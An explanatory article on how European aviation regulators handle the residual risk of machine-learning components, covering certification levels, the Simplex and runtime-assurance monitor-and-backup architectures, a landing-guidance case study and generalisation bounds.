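# AI safety risk mitigation in aviation: protecting against the uncertainty that machine-learning assurance leaves behind

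## How aviation certifies software, and what machine learning leaves uncertain

AI safety risk mitigation is the part of European aviation guidance on machine learning that deals with the risk left when a developer cannot fully show how a learned model will behave. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides the case for trusting an AI system into four groups of objectives, or building blocks, and this is one of them. In practice, it means adding protection around the model, such as a monitor that checks it and a conventional function that can take over. It is needed because the way aviation approves software does not match the way machine learning produces it. A landing aid for small aircraft illustrates the mismatch.

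In 2020 and 2021 the Swiss company Daedalean and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) studied a camera-based system that finds a runway and guides an aircraft towards it. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. Conventional software prepares each camera image, and a neural network then locates the runway in it and estimates the runway's shape. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters tuned on examples, in this case images. Conventional software then converts the runway's shape into a position and smooths the result over time. The pilot sees how far the aircraft has strayed sideways and vertically from the intended glide path.

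The team flew eighteen approaches over two flights in Florida in March 2021, with FAA researchers present. Daedalean's report on its own system concludes that the system performed well and that the team understood the cases in which it failed. Eighteen approaches can reveal a common fault but not one that occurs once in a million landings, and aircraft certification is largely about such rare faults. Runway detection is also an early step in guidance. As *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) points out, later stages compute the aircraft's position from the detected runway, so a detection error can compromise the whole guidance system.

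### Severity, probability and assurance levels

To certify a system, engineers first list its functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped working or gave a wrong result. They call each outcome a failure condition and grade it by severity. A Minor condition reduces safety margins or increases the crew's workload slightly, and a Major one does so significantly. A Hazardous condition may overload the crew or kill a small number of occupants. A Catastrophic one would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people.

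Failures with worse effects must be rarer. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) reproduces the scale from the industry standard ARP4754A. The last column gives the development assurance level, which sets how rigorously engineers must develop the function.

| Severity of the failure condition | Probability per flight hour | Development assurance level |
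|---|---|---|
| Minor | above 1 in 100,000 | D |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million | C |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion | B |
| Catastrophic | below 1 in a billion | A |

Regulators call the bottom band "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects the condition to occur in the entire operational life of all aircraft of the type. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the figure from an overall aim of less than one accident from system failures per 10 million flight hours. Dividing that rate among about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident in a large aircraft, a number that is assumed rather than counted, gives each a limit of one per billion flight hours. The target applies to large aircraft, and regulators generally accept looser ones for small aircraft of the kind that flew in Florida. A low probability is not enough by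 itself, because European standards for large aeroplanes require designers to assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is.

These probabilities apply to software only indirectly. Hardware wears out and fails at random, so engineers can estimate its failure rate. Code doesn't wear out, but either contains an error or does not. As EASA notes in its Concept Paper of March 2024, safety assessments do not put a number on software reliability. They rely on the development assurance level instead. A Level A function requires far more checking than a Level D function, and the regulator accepts that this work has adequately reduced the risk of a dangerous error. The one-in-a-billion calculation then covers the hardware that runs the code and the inputs that reach it, while confidence in the code depends on the quality of the development process.

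The level depends on what the aircraft does with the output, so two analyses of runway detection can differ. In an illustrative hazard table, Durand and colleagues rate "runway not detected" as Major, at Level C, with a permitted probability of 1 in 10,000 per approach (not directly comparable with the hourly figures above). They rate a wrong pitch angle as Catastrophic, with a probability that must stay below one in a billion. EASA, discussing the Daedalean system as a whole, concludes that it can contribute to failure conditions up to Hazardous. The ratings can differ because a system that fails to find the runway leaves the pilot without an aid, whereas one that shows false guidance without warning may lead the pilot somewhere the aircraft should not be. Balduzzi and colleagues analyse that case separately from the loss of guidance.

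### Tracing a requirement to code, and losing the trace

For airborne software, the rigour comes largely from a standard called DO-178C, whose central requirement is traceability. Each software requirement must be linked to the code that implements it, the tests that check that code and the results of those tests. The links must also run backwards, so that a reviewer can trace any line of code to the requirement behind it. A complete set of links gives assurance that the program does everything specified in the requirements and contains nothing extra. Ruling out extra code is equally important because code without a purpose can introduce unintended behaviour that goes unnoticed.

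An engineer designing a controller to damp an aircraft's yaw, its side-to-side swing, derives the parameters from the physics of the aircraft, writes them into the code and can justify each one. There is no equivalent physics from which to derive a runway detector. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) observe in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* that nobody can write down every way a runway may look across all sensors, weather and light. Developers therefore collect very large numbers of images and assume that these will complete the specification, which leaves part of the requirement implicit in the data.

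The chain breaks a second time between requirement and code. Durand and colleagues give three reasons. First, a model may hold millions of parameters, and different inputs use different subsets of them, so the effect of any one parameter on the output is impossible to follow. Second, training sets the parameters from examples, so an engineer would have to trace a value to the data to justify it. Third, the model builds intermediate representations of the image that a human reader cannot match to any requirement. The code that runs the network may be short, clean and fully traceable, but it explains very little because the parameters determine what the network does. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) write in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that data essentially determine the behaviour of a learned algorithm, as instructions do for a classical one.

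Without the trace, a developer cannot use the standard argument that unintended behaviour is absent. Vidot and colleagues accept this and list mislabelled data, bias and a poor learning process among the possible causes of such behaviour. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still warns that the behaviour of learned systems may be hard to describe fully through the usual flow-down of requirements. Developers commonly fall back on testing the model with data held back from training, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) reports that assurance of a neural network often consists only of such testing.

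Some engineers think the loss is tolerable. Durand and colleagues propose treating a model as a black box and assessing it much as certification assesses hardware, by measuring how often it fails across its stated operating conditions and comparing the result with the permitted probability. They argue that looking inside the network may help with debugging but is not necessary for the certification argument. This approach is practicable for large networks, but the comparison with hardware is limited, because a worn part fails at random, while a fixed network that misreads a given image will misread it every time. The network's failure rate in service therefore depends on how often such images turn up, so any quoted rate is a claim about the world outside the aircraft as well as about the model. Durand and colleagues themselves report EASA's view that an estimated failure probability is necessary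 but not sufficient.

### Four sources of uncertainty

Aviation engineers often lack precise failure rates for ordinary components, and existing guidance tells them to account for this uncertainty conservatively. EASA keeps that rule for machine learning and adds a distinction from the wider literature on risk between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in the data, such as sensor noise or labelling errors. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, either because the training data do not adequately cover the model's operational design domain (the stated conditions and input ranges in which it is intended to work) or because the definition of that domain is incomplete. EASA notes that adding suitable training data reduces epistemic uncertainty, but some aleatory uncertainty remains.

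The two terms are useful, but a runway detector faces at least four different problems, and they respond differently to more data.

The camera in the Florida tests had a fixed aperture and a short maximum exposure time, so in poor light its pictures came out darker than the scene looked to the people on board. Random noise in such pictures is aleatory, meaning that more images will not remove it, though a better camera might reduce it. Engineers can at least measure this noise repeatedly and give it a probability distribution that others can check.

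**Training data may be too scarce or of the wrong kind.** A training set may include many landing approaches at noon but hardly any at dusk. This is the most tractable form of epistemic uncertainty, because a developer who knows about the gap can collect the missing data. Outsiders often cannot tell whether the developer has done so. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents open datasets for vision-based landing, finds that studies of the task typically rely on proprietary data or a single simulator and rarely describe the operational design domain in detail.

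More data also has a narrower effect than the general rule suggests. Delseny and colleagues distinguish three errors that arise in learning. Estimation error occurs because the training set is only a sample of the possible inputs. Approximation error occurs because the chosen family of models may contain no function close enough to the right one. Optimisation error occurs because training may settle on worse parameters than the best available. A larger sample directly addresses estimation error, but it may not help if the network is the wrong kind or training has got stuck.

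**Behaviour between the tested points.** Even a good test set is a scatter of points in an enormous space of images. Statistical learning theory offers a bound on what may happen elsewhere. Write r for the model's true error over all possible data and r̂ for its measured error on a sample S. In the form that Vidot and colleagues give, the bound is

Pr(|r − r̂| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where ε depends on the complexity of the model, the size of the sample and the chosen δ. In words: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the true error lies within ε of the measured one. A developer wants both quantities small, and a larger sample generally tightens the bound.

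This is real evidence, but it only bounds the model's average error rate across the whole population of images, so the model could still be wrong about the next one. This matters because a small change in the input to a neural network can sometimes cause a large change in its output. Mathematical proof can rule this out for a defined range of changes, but Durand and colleagues judged in 2023 that such methods were too slow for real aviation models. The methods also dealt mostly with noise in individual pixels, whereas realistic changes include brightness and scale. EASA asks applicants to turn the bound into a safety margin on the performance figures. If the margin is too large to be workable, EASA suggests constraining the learning process further or changing the system's architecture.

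A machine-learning system can encounter conditions that nobody thought to specify. The operational design domain of the Daedalean system lists altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day, weather, brightness and contrast. If construction sheeting covered half the runway, every item on the list could be within its limits while the picture resembled nothing in the training set. This too is epistemic uncertainty, and in hindsight, photographing the sheeting and retraining the model would remove it. Before the event, nobody knows what to photograph, and more images from the same airports under the same listed conditions do not help.

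The last problem is the hardest to quantify. A credible probability estimate requires a defined population to sample from, and no one has defined a population that includes unlisted conditions. The learning-theory bound does not solve this, because it holds only if the images encountered in operation come from the same distribution as the sample. EASA concedes in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to aviation safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation.

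There is a modest precedent for regulating a risk without quantifying it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the safety of systems in large aeroplanes, exempts certain emergency-exit and lighting equipment from the general probability requirement because evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine the probability of the relevant failure conditions. The agency instead asks for particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability. The precedent is limited because it concerns cabin equipment and not perception.

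### EASA and its AI levels

The European Union's aviation safety regulator, EASA, has developed the most detailed public scheme for approving machine learning in aircraft. The scheme sorts applications by how people and machines divide the work. At Level 1, the system assists a human by improving the information they receive (1A) or supporting a decision (1B). At Level 2, human-AI teaming, the system can select and carry out actions while the human oversees and can override it; the human keeps full authority at 2A and shares some of it at 2B. At Level 3, advanced automation, the human steps in only after an alert (3A) or takes no part in the operation (3B). EASA has since added a Level 0 for automated handling of information with no link to decisions. In June 2026, it published for comment a draft that extends its technical guidance to Level 3 (EASA, 2026).

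The AI level and the development assurance level measure different things. The Daedalean system only displays advice, so it is at Level 1A, the lowest AI level in the 2024 guidance, but it can still contribute to a Hazardous failure. Connecting it to an autopilot would raise the possible severity of a failure, and probably the AI level.

On the usual scale, a Hazardous failure condition calls for Level B. EASA will at first refuse applications in which the machine-learning constituent, the bounded part that holds the model and its data processing, contains any item at Level A or B. It cites limited operational experience and the lack of accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives. A function that needs Level B therefore cannot rely on the learned model alone, however well the model performed in Florida. Engineers already knew how to add a monitor and a simpler backup around a component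 they did not fully trust. The designer must work out what to add to the rest of the system, and how much those additions can make up for incomplete evidence about the model.

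## Monitors and backups before 2020

The first edition of the industry standard ARP4754 (1996) lists two designs that protect an aircraft from a faulty function by adding a monitor or a backup. In the active-monitor design, a monitor checks a complex function and disconnects its output, or marks it invalid, when it detects a problem. This protects the aircraft from false information but leaves it without the function. In the backup design, a second function takes over, but only if the first detects its own failure and hands over. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) observe in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that industry soon found such simple patterns impractical alone and began to combine them, so that a backup takes over when a monitor rejects the complex function.

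### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of this combination came from industrial computing. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) described factories that kept outdated control software because a faulty upgrade could stop production. The standard protection was to run the same program on several computers and use the majority output. This protects against a broken computer but not against a design error, which every copy shares. It also makes upgrades difficult, because a new program has no effect until it runs on most of the computers, and at that point a fault in it brings the system down.

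Their solution, the Simplex architecture, uses two controllers that need not produce the same output as long as both meet the same basic requirements. Sha and colleagues compare them to an airliner's pressurised cabin and its oxygen masks. The cabin is far more comfortable, but either will keep the passengers alive. An advanced controller can pursue performance while a simple one guarantees only safety. All communication between the advanced controller and the rest of the system passes through a trusted safety unit, which can block it. To demonstrate the idea, the team balanced an upright pendulum by computer and invited audiences to insert bugs into the control software while it ran. They report that the changes could improve the control but never degrade it.

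*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of class slides by Foo, summarises the 2001 paper in which Sha developed the principle. In one example, engineers can prove that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove it for a fast one, so they run the fast program first and pass its output to the slow one. If the list is already in order, the slow program finishes quickly, and if not, it corrects the mistakes. Another example is the Boeing 777, whose flight control software pairs a sophisticated new controller with a secondary one based on the older 747. The slides list neural networks among the hard-to-verify technologies that could serve as the high-performance component.

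For a physical machine, the designer must know from which states the simple controller can still rescue it. Engineers describe the machine's condition by a vector x, which may hold its position, speed and angle. Each physical or safety limit then takes the form aᵢᵀx ≤ 1, and together the limits enclose a region of permitted states. Not every permitted state is recoverable, because a car one metre from a wall has not yet hit it but may be moving too fast to stop. Sha's method looks for a smaller region inside the limits, an ellipsoid of the form

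xᵀPx ≤ 1

where the matrix P is chosen so that the quantity xᵀPx falls whenever the simple controller is in charge. Mathematicians call such a quantity a Lyapunov function, and it behaves rather like energy draining out of a swinging pendulum. If the machine is inside the ellipsoid when the simple controller takes over, it stays inside and settles towards its target. The advanced controller may therefore do anything at all, provided that the switch happens before the machine leaves the ellipsoid.

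The guarantee depends on a good mathematical model of the machine, and damage to an aircraft can make that model wrong. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so the simple controller and the switching logic must run correctly. Researchers disagree about how much of this the designer must prove in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that requires extensive verification of the backup and the monitor, and another that assumes nothing about the backup and checks its plans during operation. In the second approach, the system always keeps the latest trajectory that passed the check and can revert to it.

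*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that the second approach can be safe. In one of its case studies, neural networks steer groups of F-16 fighters without collisions, even though the networks occasionally issue unsafe commands. The approach allows even the backup to be an unverified neural network, although someone still has to verify the checker.

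### From control theory to an aviation standard

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace how the idea entered flight control. Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory called it "runtime assurance" in 2013. In 2015 Schierman and colleagues extended it from a single controller to several layers, from the inner control loop up to mission planning for a fleet, and allowed more than one backup. In 2016 Hook and colleagues proposed using it to bring cheap, advanced autopilots into light aircraft, and reported preliminary trials on crewed and uncrewed platforms. They also argued that developers should get partial credit for assurance work they have done on the complex function.

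The standards organisation ASTM International turned these ideas into a standard practice, F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft. The second, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is still intended mainly for unmanned aircraft but allows wider use. It presents runtime assurance as an alternative or supplement to the assurance developers normally establish during design. The complex function can be any component that has not gone through accepted aviation processes, including a learned model or a part bought from the car industry. ASTM hopes developers will also be able to update the complex function after certification with little new approval work, because the safety argument depends on the parts around it.

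According to Nagarajan and colleagues, those surrounding parts must meet the assurance level that the task would otherwise have required of the complex function. If the task calls for Level A, the monitor, the switch and the backup all need Level A. The designer must also show coverage, meaning that wherever the complex function will operate, some monitor can detect its misbehaviour and some backup can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the designer must add it or prohibit the complex function from operating there.

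### One control cycle

A small drone might, for example, inspect a building site beside a busy road. A neural network plans its path, and the drone must not cross the fence between the site and the road. In ASTM's architecture, one cycle runs as follows.

1. **Trusted inputs.** An input manager gathers the drone's position and speed. Data from assured sources can go straight through. The input manager cleans up other data and compares them with independent measurements and known models of motion. A position that jumps 200 metres in a tenth of a second fails this check.
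2. **Safety boundary.** The monitor holds a limit that the designer has worked out in advance. The fence itself is what ASTM calls a predefined bound, and crossing it counts as a failure of the whole runtime-assurance system. The monitor works to a stricter limit, the trigger threshold, which lies some distance inside the fence.
3. **Monitor decision.** The monitor compares the drone's motion with the threshold. It can also check the network's command directly, in which case the command first passes through the input manager.
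4. **Switch.** While the drone is within the threshold, the switch passes on the network's command. Once the drone exceeds it, the monitor selects a backup and the switch passes on the backup's command instead.
5. **Recovery.** The backup brakes the drone and holds it in a hover. The monitor may later return control to the network if its behaviour has become acceptable.

The monitor in this example needs only the drone's position and speed, which conventional instruments can measure. It doesn't require an explanation of why the network chose its path or an assessment of whether the path was a good one.

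### Why the monitor must act early

The threshold must be far enough from the fence for the drone to stop in time. Suppose the drone flies at the fence at 20 metres per second and the backup can slow it by 4 metres per second every second. Its braking distance is v²/2a, or 50 metres. If the brakes take effect half a second after the drone crosses the threshold, it travels another 10 metres. If its position reading may be wrong by up to 5 metres, the threshold must be at least 65 metres from the fence.

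That figure assumes the drone holds a steady speed during the half-second delay, which is optimistic because the network is still in control and may be giving wrong commands. If the drone accelerates towards the fence at 4 metres per second squared, it reaches 22 metres per second before braking starts. The table shows the effect for this drone and a faster one.

| | 20 m/s, steady | 20 m/s, accelerating | 30 m/s, accelerating |
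|---|---|---|---|
| Distance covered during the delay | 10 m | 10.5 m | 15.5 m |
| Braking distance | 50 m | 60.5 m | 128 m |
| Position error | 5 m | 5 m | 5 m |
| Minimum distance from threshold to fence | 65 m | 76 m | 148.5 m |

A designer who chose 65 metres could find the drone 11 metres beyond the fence, even though every protective part worked as designed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to avoid this error, which is to shrink the region from which the backup can recover by a margin based on the fastest possible change in the machine's state and the length of one time step. The delay also needs a guaranteed upper limit. For a version of Simplex with three computers, Sha and colleagues prove that the other two will remove a faulty lead computer within two sampling periods of its violation becoming detectable, where the period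 is the longest that any of the three uses. With readings every tenth of a second, that alone could take 0.2 seconds of the half-second allowance.

With a larger margin, the backup will sometimes interrupt safe flying. ASTM allows the threshold to change during flight, so a slow drone could work closer to the fence than a fast one. The designer must also decide when to hand control back to the network. If the monitor did so as soon as the drone was back inside the threshold, the network might steer it straight out again, and control could switch rapidly between the network and the backup. Nagarajan and colleagues list this problem, known as chattering, among those a designer must consider.

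### Automatic ground collision avoidance

ASTM's first worked example is a system that stops an aircraft from flying into the ground. The US Air Force began fitting such a system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, to F-16 fighters in 2014. It predicts the aircraft's path over a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to run out of room to recover, the system rolls it upright, pulls it into a climb and then returns control to the pilot. ASTM's practice expressly allows the untrusted "complex function" to be a human, and here it is the pilot, who may have lost consciousness or misjudged a dive.

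The Air Force credits the system with saving several pilots. Fenn and colleagues consider the evidence for runtime assurance in aviation compelling, and cite a 2011 paper on a version of the system for aircraft with analogue flight controls. The rescues show that a monitor can wait until the last safe moment and still take over in time, even with the delays of a real aircraft. They are weaker evidence about machine learning, because the monitor never has to check whether the pilot has seen the world correctly. It needs the aircraft's position and motion, a map and a model of how the aircraft climbs.

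### When the monitored function is perception

The runway detector described earlier is harder to monitor. A conventional monitor could reject a runway that jumps across the picture between frames or has an impossible shape. But if the network steadily marks a parallel taxiway as the runway, both checks pass, because the shape is plausible and the position is consistent between frames. To catch the error, the monitor would have to find the real runway, which is the task that required a neural network.

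Fenn and colleagues at BAE Systems, the University of York and NASA's Ames Research Center describe this difficulty in detail. Many monitors that look for out-of-distribution inputs (those unlike the training data) are themselves machine-learned. A monitor that checks whether the aircraft is within its operational design domain needs a complete definition of that domain, and it is doubtful that perception can have one. Other inputs look ordinary but still make the network fail, and it is hard to specify a monitor for problems nobody has foreseen. If the logic that weighs this uncertainty is itself complex or learned, assuring the protective layer becomes at least as hard as assuring the original function.

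Routine image processing can undermine the separation between the monitor and the network. Developers usually clean and rescale an image before the network receives it. If the monitor receives the same prepared image, the preparation software must meet the monitor's high assurance level. Otherwise, the monitor relies on data that nobody has assured to that level.

One solution is to give the monitor its own sensor. A light meter, for example, could warn that the scene is too dark for a network trained on bright images. This works for conditions that engineers already know to be harmful, but a light meter would not react to construction sheeting on the runway. Fenn and colleagues also report Jha, Rushby and Shankar's argument that the main system's perception will surely be better resourced than the monitor's. Satellite navigation could reveal that the camera system had picked the wrong strip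 of tarmac. But a satellite position accurate enough to expose every dangerous error in the guidance would also be accurate enough to land by, which would make the camera largely unnecessary.

Monitored perception can still be useful despite this difficulty. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, applied Simplex to a laboratory in which a camera system tracked model cars that had been colliding. Her version improved the tracking and reported its confidence in each car's location, so that a car could stop when its location was uncertain. In trials it reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time. That was a clear improvement for the laboratory, but an error rate near 1% is very high by the standards of aircraft certification, and an aircraft on approach cannot stop. Work on the problem continues in robotics, where *Synergistic Simplex* (2026)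 applies the architecture to perception instead of control and has the learned and safety-assured parts cooperate.

The assurance levels raise a separate problem. Fenn and colleagues explain that under current aviation practice, a Level A protective layer allows the function inside it to drop to Level C but no lower. ASTM's architecture, however, is meant for functions with no accepted assurance. Current practice also requires that the monitor detect every failure condition of the learned function under all operating conditions, and that no such failure can disable the monitor. Physical and software separation may satisfy the last requirement, but Fenn and colleagues think it is unclear whether a learned function can reach even Level C, or whether any monitor can detect all of its failures.

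### Three other arrangements

Fenn and colleagues examine three alternatives from recent research, two of them designed for road vehicles. Each checks something narrower than whether the network is right.

Value overriding, which Groß and colleagues proposed in 2022, replaces a network's output with a worst-case value when the network's own estimate of its uncertainty passes a set limit. For example, if a network is too uncertain about how slippery a road is, the system assumes the worst case and the car brakes early. The method is simple and needs no second perception system, but it requires a worst-case value that is safe to use. A runway's position has no obvious one, since an error to the left may be as dangerous as an error to the right. The method also fails when the network is wrong but confident, as networks can be with unfamiliar inputs.

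A more elaborate version accepts more uncertainty when the situation seems less risky. Fenn and colleagues point out that this is circular, because judging the situation is generally a perception task, so the system would need assured perception to assure perception. They add that trading safety margin for performance conflicts with the fail-safe principles behind aircraft certification, which call for margins against unforeseeable conditions. They conclude that regulators are unlikely to accept the method in its present form for functions at the higher assurance levels.

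In function modification, conventional software alters the network's output to satisfy a safety property. Schuster and colleagues (2022) apply this to networks that draw boxes around obstacles. They measure the overlap between a predicted box and the true one by dividing the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. From the overlaps seen in training, they calculate the smallest enlargement that guarantees the box will contain the whole obstacle.

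The proof holds only when the overlap is above zero. If the network misses an obstacle completely, there is no box to enlarge. The guarantee also covers only overlaps as good as those seen in training, so it still depends on how well the network generalises. For collision avoidance, a box that is too large is usually safer than one that is too small, although an unnecessary manoeuvre can also be a hazard. Enlarging the box helps a landing aid much less, because a larger box around a runway doesn't show the pilot where the centreline is.

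The third arrangement, input partitioning, divides the possible inputs between a learned function and a conventional one. Damour and colleagues (2021) applied it to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that normally uses large lookup tables. Neural networks replace the tables for most inputs, and a conventional table handles the inputs on which the developers know the networks perform poorly. The developers proved mathematically that the networks and the table agree where they should. This proof is stronger evidence than any runtime monitor described so far can offer, and it is possible because ACAS Xu already has a conventional solution to compare the networks with.

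No such table exists for finding runways in pictures. Fenn and colleagues also point out that a conventional backup able to cover every input could do the whole job, so there must be some other reason to use a network. In ACAS Xu, the reason is that networks save a good deal of memory and power. Those are engineering benefits rather than safety benefits. The arrangement does not reduce the assurance required, because each channel is solely responsible for its share of the inputs and the networks must therefore meet the full assurance level of the function.

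### Licensing an AI agent

Two proposals from 2019, one by Nuñez and colleagues and one by the ECATA Group, took a different approach and suggested licensing an AI agent somewhat as authorities license a pilot. EASA later cited both alongside the monitor-and-backup approach. The comparison with pilots is attractive because aviation already trusts them, though nobody can trace their reasoning to a written requirement. Examiners test what a pilot knows and can do, limit the licence to certain aircraft and conditions, and repeat the checks at intervals.

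An examiner, however, sees a pilot make only a few landings. Those few are good evidence because people have broadly similar eyesight and common sense, and because long experience shows how licensed pilots cope with situations the test left out. A neural network might pass the same test and then fail to recognise a runway that any human pilot would see at once. Until examiners have as much experience of how such networks fail, licensing one would take a far larger test than licensing a pilot.

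## The four building blocks and the first neural-network studies, 2020 to 2021

EASA set up an internal task force on artificial intelligence in October 2018. By the time the agency published its first plan in February 2020, companies had already applied to certify aircraft projects that made limited use of machine learning. Manufacturers expected the first approvals of pilot-assistance systems in 2025 and self-flying airliners from about 2035. Existing aircraft design rules allowed for such systems, but EASA lacked agreed methods for showing that a learned model complied with them. In the plan, *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0*, EASA (2020) divided the missing methods into four building blocks. One of them, AI safety risk mitigation, made monitors and backups a formal part of the case for approving a learned system.

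### What each block was meant to show

The trustworthiness analysis links an application to the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines, in which an expert group listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI: accountability, technical robustness and safety, oversight, privacy and data governance, non-discrimination and fairness, transparency, and societal and environmental well-being. A developer must work through all seven before EASA evaluates the application itself. For a runway detector, robustness matters far more than non-discrimination, but EASA wanted the analysis for every application.

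When a program learns from examples, the link between requirement and code is lost. Learning assurance replaces it with evidence from the developer that the data are complete and correct, that the test data are independent of the training data, and that the model is accurate enough. EASA described the aim as confidence that the application supports its intended function, "opening the 'AI black box' as much as practicable". A black box is a system whose behaviour people can observe without being able to follow its inner workings.

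Explainability concerns what a person can understand about how the system reached its output. EASA gives the example of a network that sorted pictures of wolves from pictures of dogs fairly accurately, but identified wolves by the snow in the background. Tests would not expose this if the test pictures also showed wolves in snow. An engineer would have to examine which features the network relied on. A runway detector could have a similar flaw if it relied on the fields around a familiar airport.

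AI safety risk mitigation covers the possibility that these efforts fall short. EASA's reason for including it was that the "'AI black box' may not always be opened to a sufficient extent", in which case supervising what the application does may be adequate. The roadmap lists five means, among others:

- keeping a human in command or in the loop;
- monitoring the output, passivating the application (making it harmless, for example by disconnecting it) and recovering through a traditional backup;
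- enclosing the learned part in rule-based software, a combination known as hybrid AI;
- monitoring the application with an independent AI agent;
- in the longer term, licensing an AI.

These means require very different things of the designer. Monitoring with a traditional backup is the same as the Simplex arrangement, and its protective parts can go through ordinary certification. An independent AI agent can't be certified that way because it raises the same doubts as the system it monitors. A human in command needs no new software but must notice the error in time. EASA acknowledged that this building block covered a wide range of solutions and might later need to be split.

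EASA expected always to require the trustworthiness analysis, but how much it asked for under the other three blocks would depend on the type of application, the criticality of its function and the relevance of the mitigations. Good mitigations might therefore make up for some missing evidence about the model. The roadmap did not specify how much, and EASA addressed the question only later, in objectives SRM-01 and SRM-02.

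### The regrouping of 2023

EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) kept four building blocks but no longer gave explainability its own. It grouped explanations for developers, auditors and accident investigators with learning assurance in a block called AI assurance. It moved explanations for pilots and air traffic controllers to a block called human factors for AI, which also covers how people and AI systems work as a team. These groups have different needs because a developer has weeks to find out whether a network relies on snow, while a pilot on final approach has seconds to decide whether to trust the display. The roadmap also added the safety and security assessments to the trustworthiness analysis.

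AI safety risk mitigation kept its name, but EASA changed its rationale slightly. In 2020 the agency presented it as a response to a model that nobody could fully inspect. In 2023 it wrote of the "residual risk" that remains in that case, and of the need to deal with the "inherent uncertainty of AI". The newer wording emphasizes how much risk is left, which a safety assessment has to establish, but gives no way to measure it. The 2023 text also omits the list of five means.

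The 2023 roadmap also extended EASA's plans beyond machine learning to systems built on explicit logic or statistics, partly because aviation's safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards AI based on explicit knowledge.

### A network between a camera and a filter

While preparing the first roadmap, EASA was also studying a real design with Daedalean, the Swiss company behind the landing aid that later flew in Florida. Their study, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a visual landing guidance system as its worked example. It concentrated on learning assurance and the trustworthiness analysis, and introduced the W-shaped process, which adds steps for data and training to the usual development sequence.

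In the later version, which Balduzzi and colleagues describe, the neural network sits between conventional software that prepares each image and conventional software that tracks the runway and filters the results, as it did in the version that flew in Florida. A program called the pose converter turns the network's outline of the runway into the aircraft's distance, altitude, glide slope and sideways deviation. A small error in the outline can become a large error in one of these values, so the team calculated how sensitive each value is to changes in the outline. A filter then combines successive estimates, and a tracker follows the runway from one image to the next.

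By design, the network receives one image at a time and has no memory of earlier ones. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the report on the follow-up study, recommends confining the learned part to the smallest possible task and leaving everything that depends on time to conventional software. It contrasts this with an "end-to-end" design, in which a network takes in camera images and moves the aircraft's controls directly. Engineers can analyse a conventional filter with established mathematics, but an end-to-end network would do the filtering through its learned parameters, where it is harder to analyse.

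Two technical parts of the design protect against a bad estimate. A detector looks for images unlike those the developers planned for, and the filter smooths out isolated errors. When the system only advises, the pilot is a third protection. The system has no second, simpler way of finding the runway, so if it withdraws its guidance, the pilot must fly the approach without it. This makes the design more like a monitor that disconnects a faulty function than like Simplex.

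### What a generalisation bound can promise

The first study's technical core is a generalisation bound, a version of the learning-theory bound given earlier. Cima and colleagues restate it in this form:

E[m(f(x), f̂(x))] < E_in + ε

Here x is a random image from the conditions in which the system will operate, f(x) is the correct answer for that image, and f̂(x) is the network's answer. The metric m scores the difference between the two answers, where lower is better, and E is the average over all such images. E_in is the average score the developer measured on the available data. The last term, ε, is an allowance for images outside those data.

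The value of the guarantee depends on the size of ε. In the simplest case, m is 1 if the network gets the runway wrong and 0 if it gets it right, so the averages are error rates. Suppose a developer tests one finished network on n independent images that played no part in its training. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, then gives

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the accepted chance that the test set happens to be misleading. With 100,000 images and δ = 0.001, ε is about 0.0059. A network that failed on 0.1% of the test images could therefore fail on up to 0.69% in operation. At ten images a second, that is almost 250 wrong images per flight hour.

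If the network makes no mistakes on the 100,000 images, the developer can claim with the same confidence that the true error rate is even lower, below about 1 in 14,500. That rate would still allow two or three errors an hour. To show that the network gets fewer than one image in a billion wrong, the developer would need to test it on about seven billion independent images without a mistake.

In practice the allowance is often larger, as the table shows for 100,000 images and δ = 0.001.

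| What the developer does | Allowance ε |
|---|---|
| Tests one finished network on independent images | 0.0059 |
| Tests 1,000 networks on the same images and keeps the best | 0.0083 |
| Tests one network on video frames worth only 2,000 independent images | 0.042 |
| Relies on the training images, with any network of a million 8-bit parameters possible | 5.3 |

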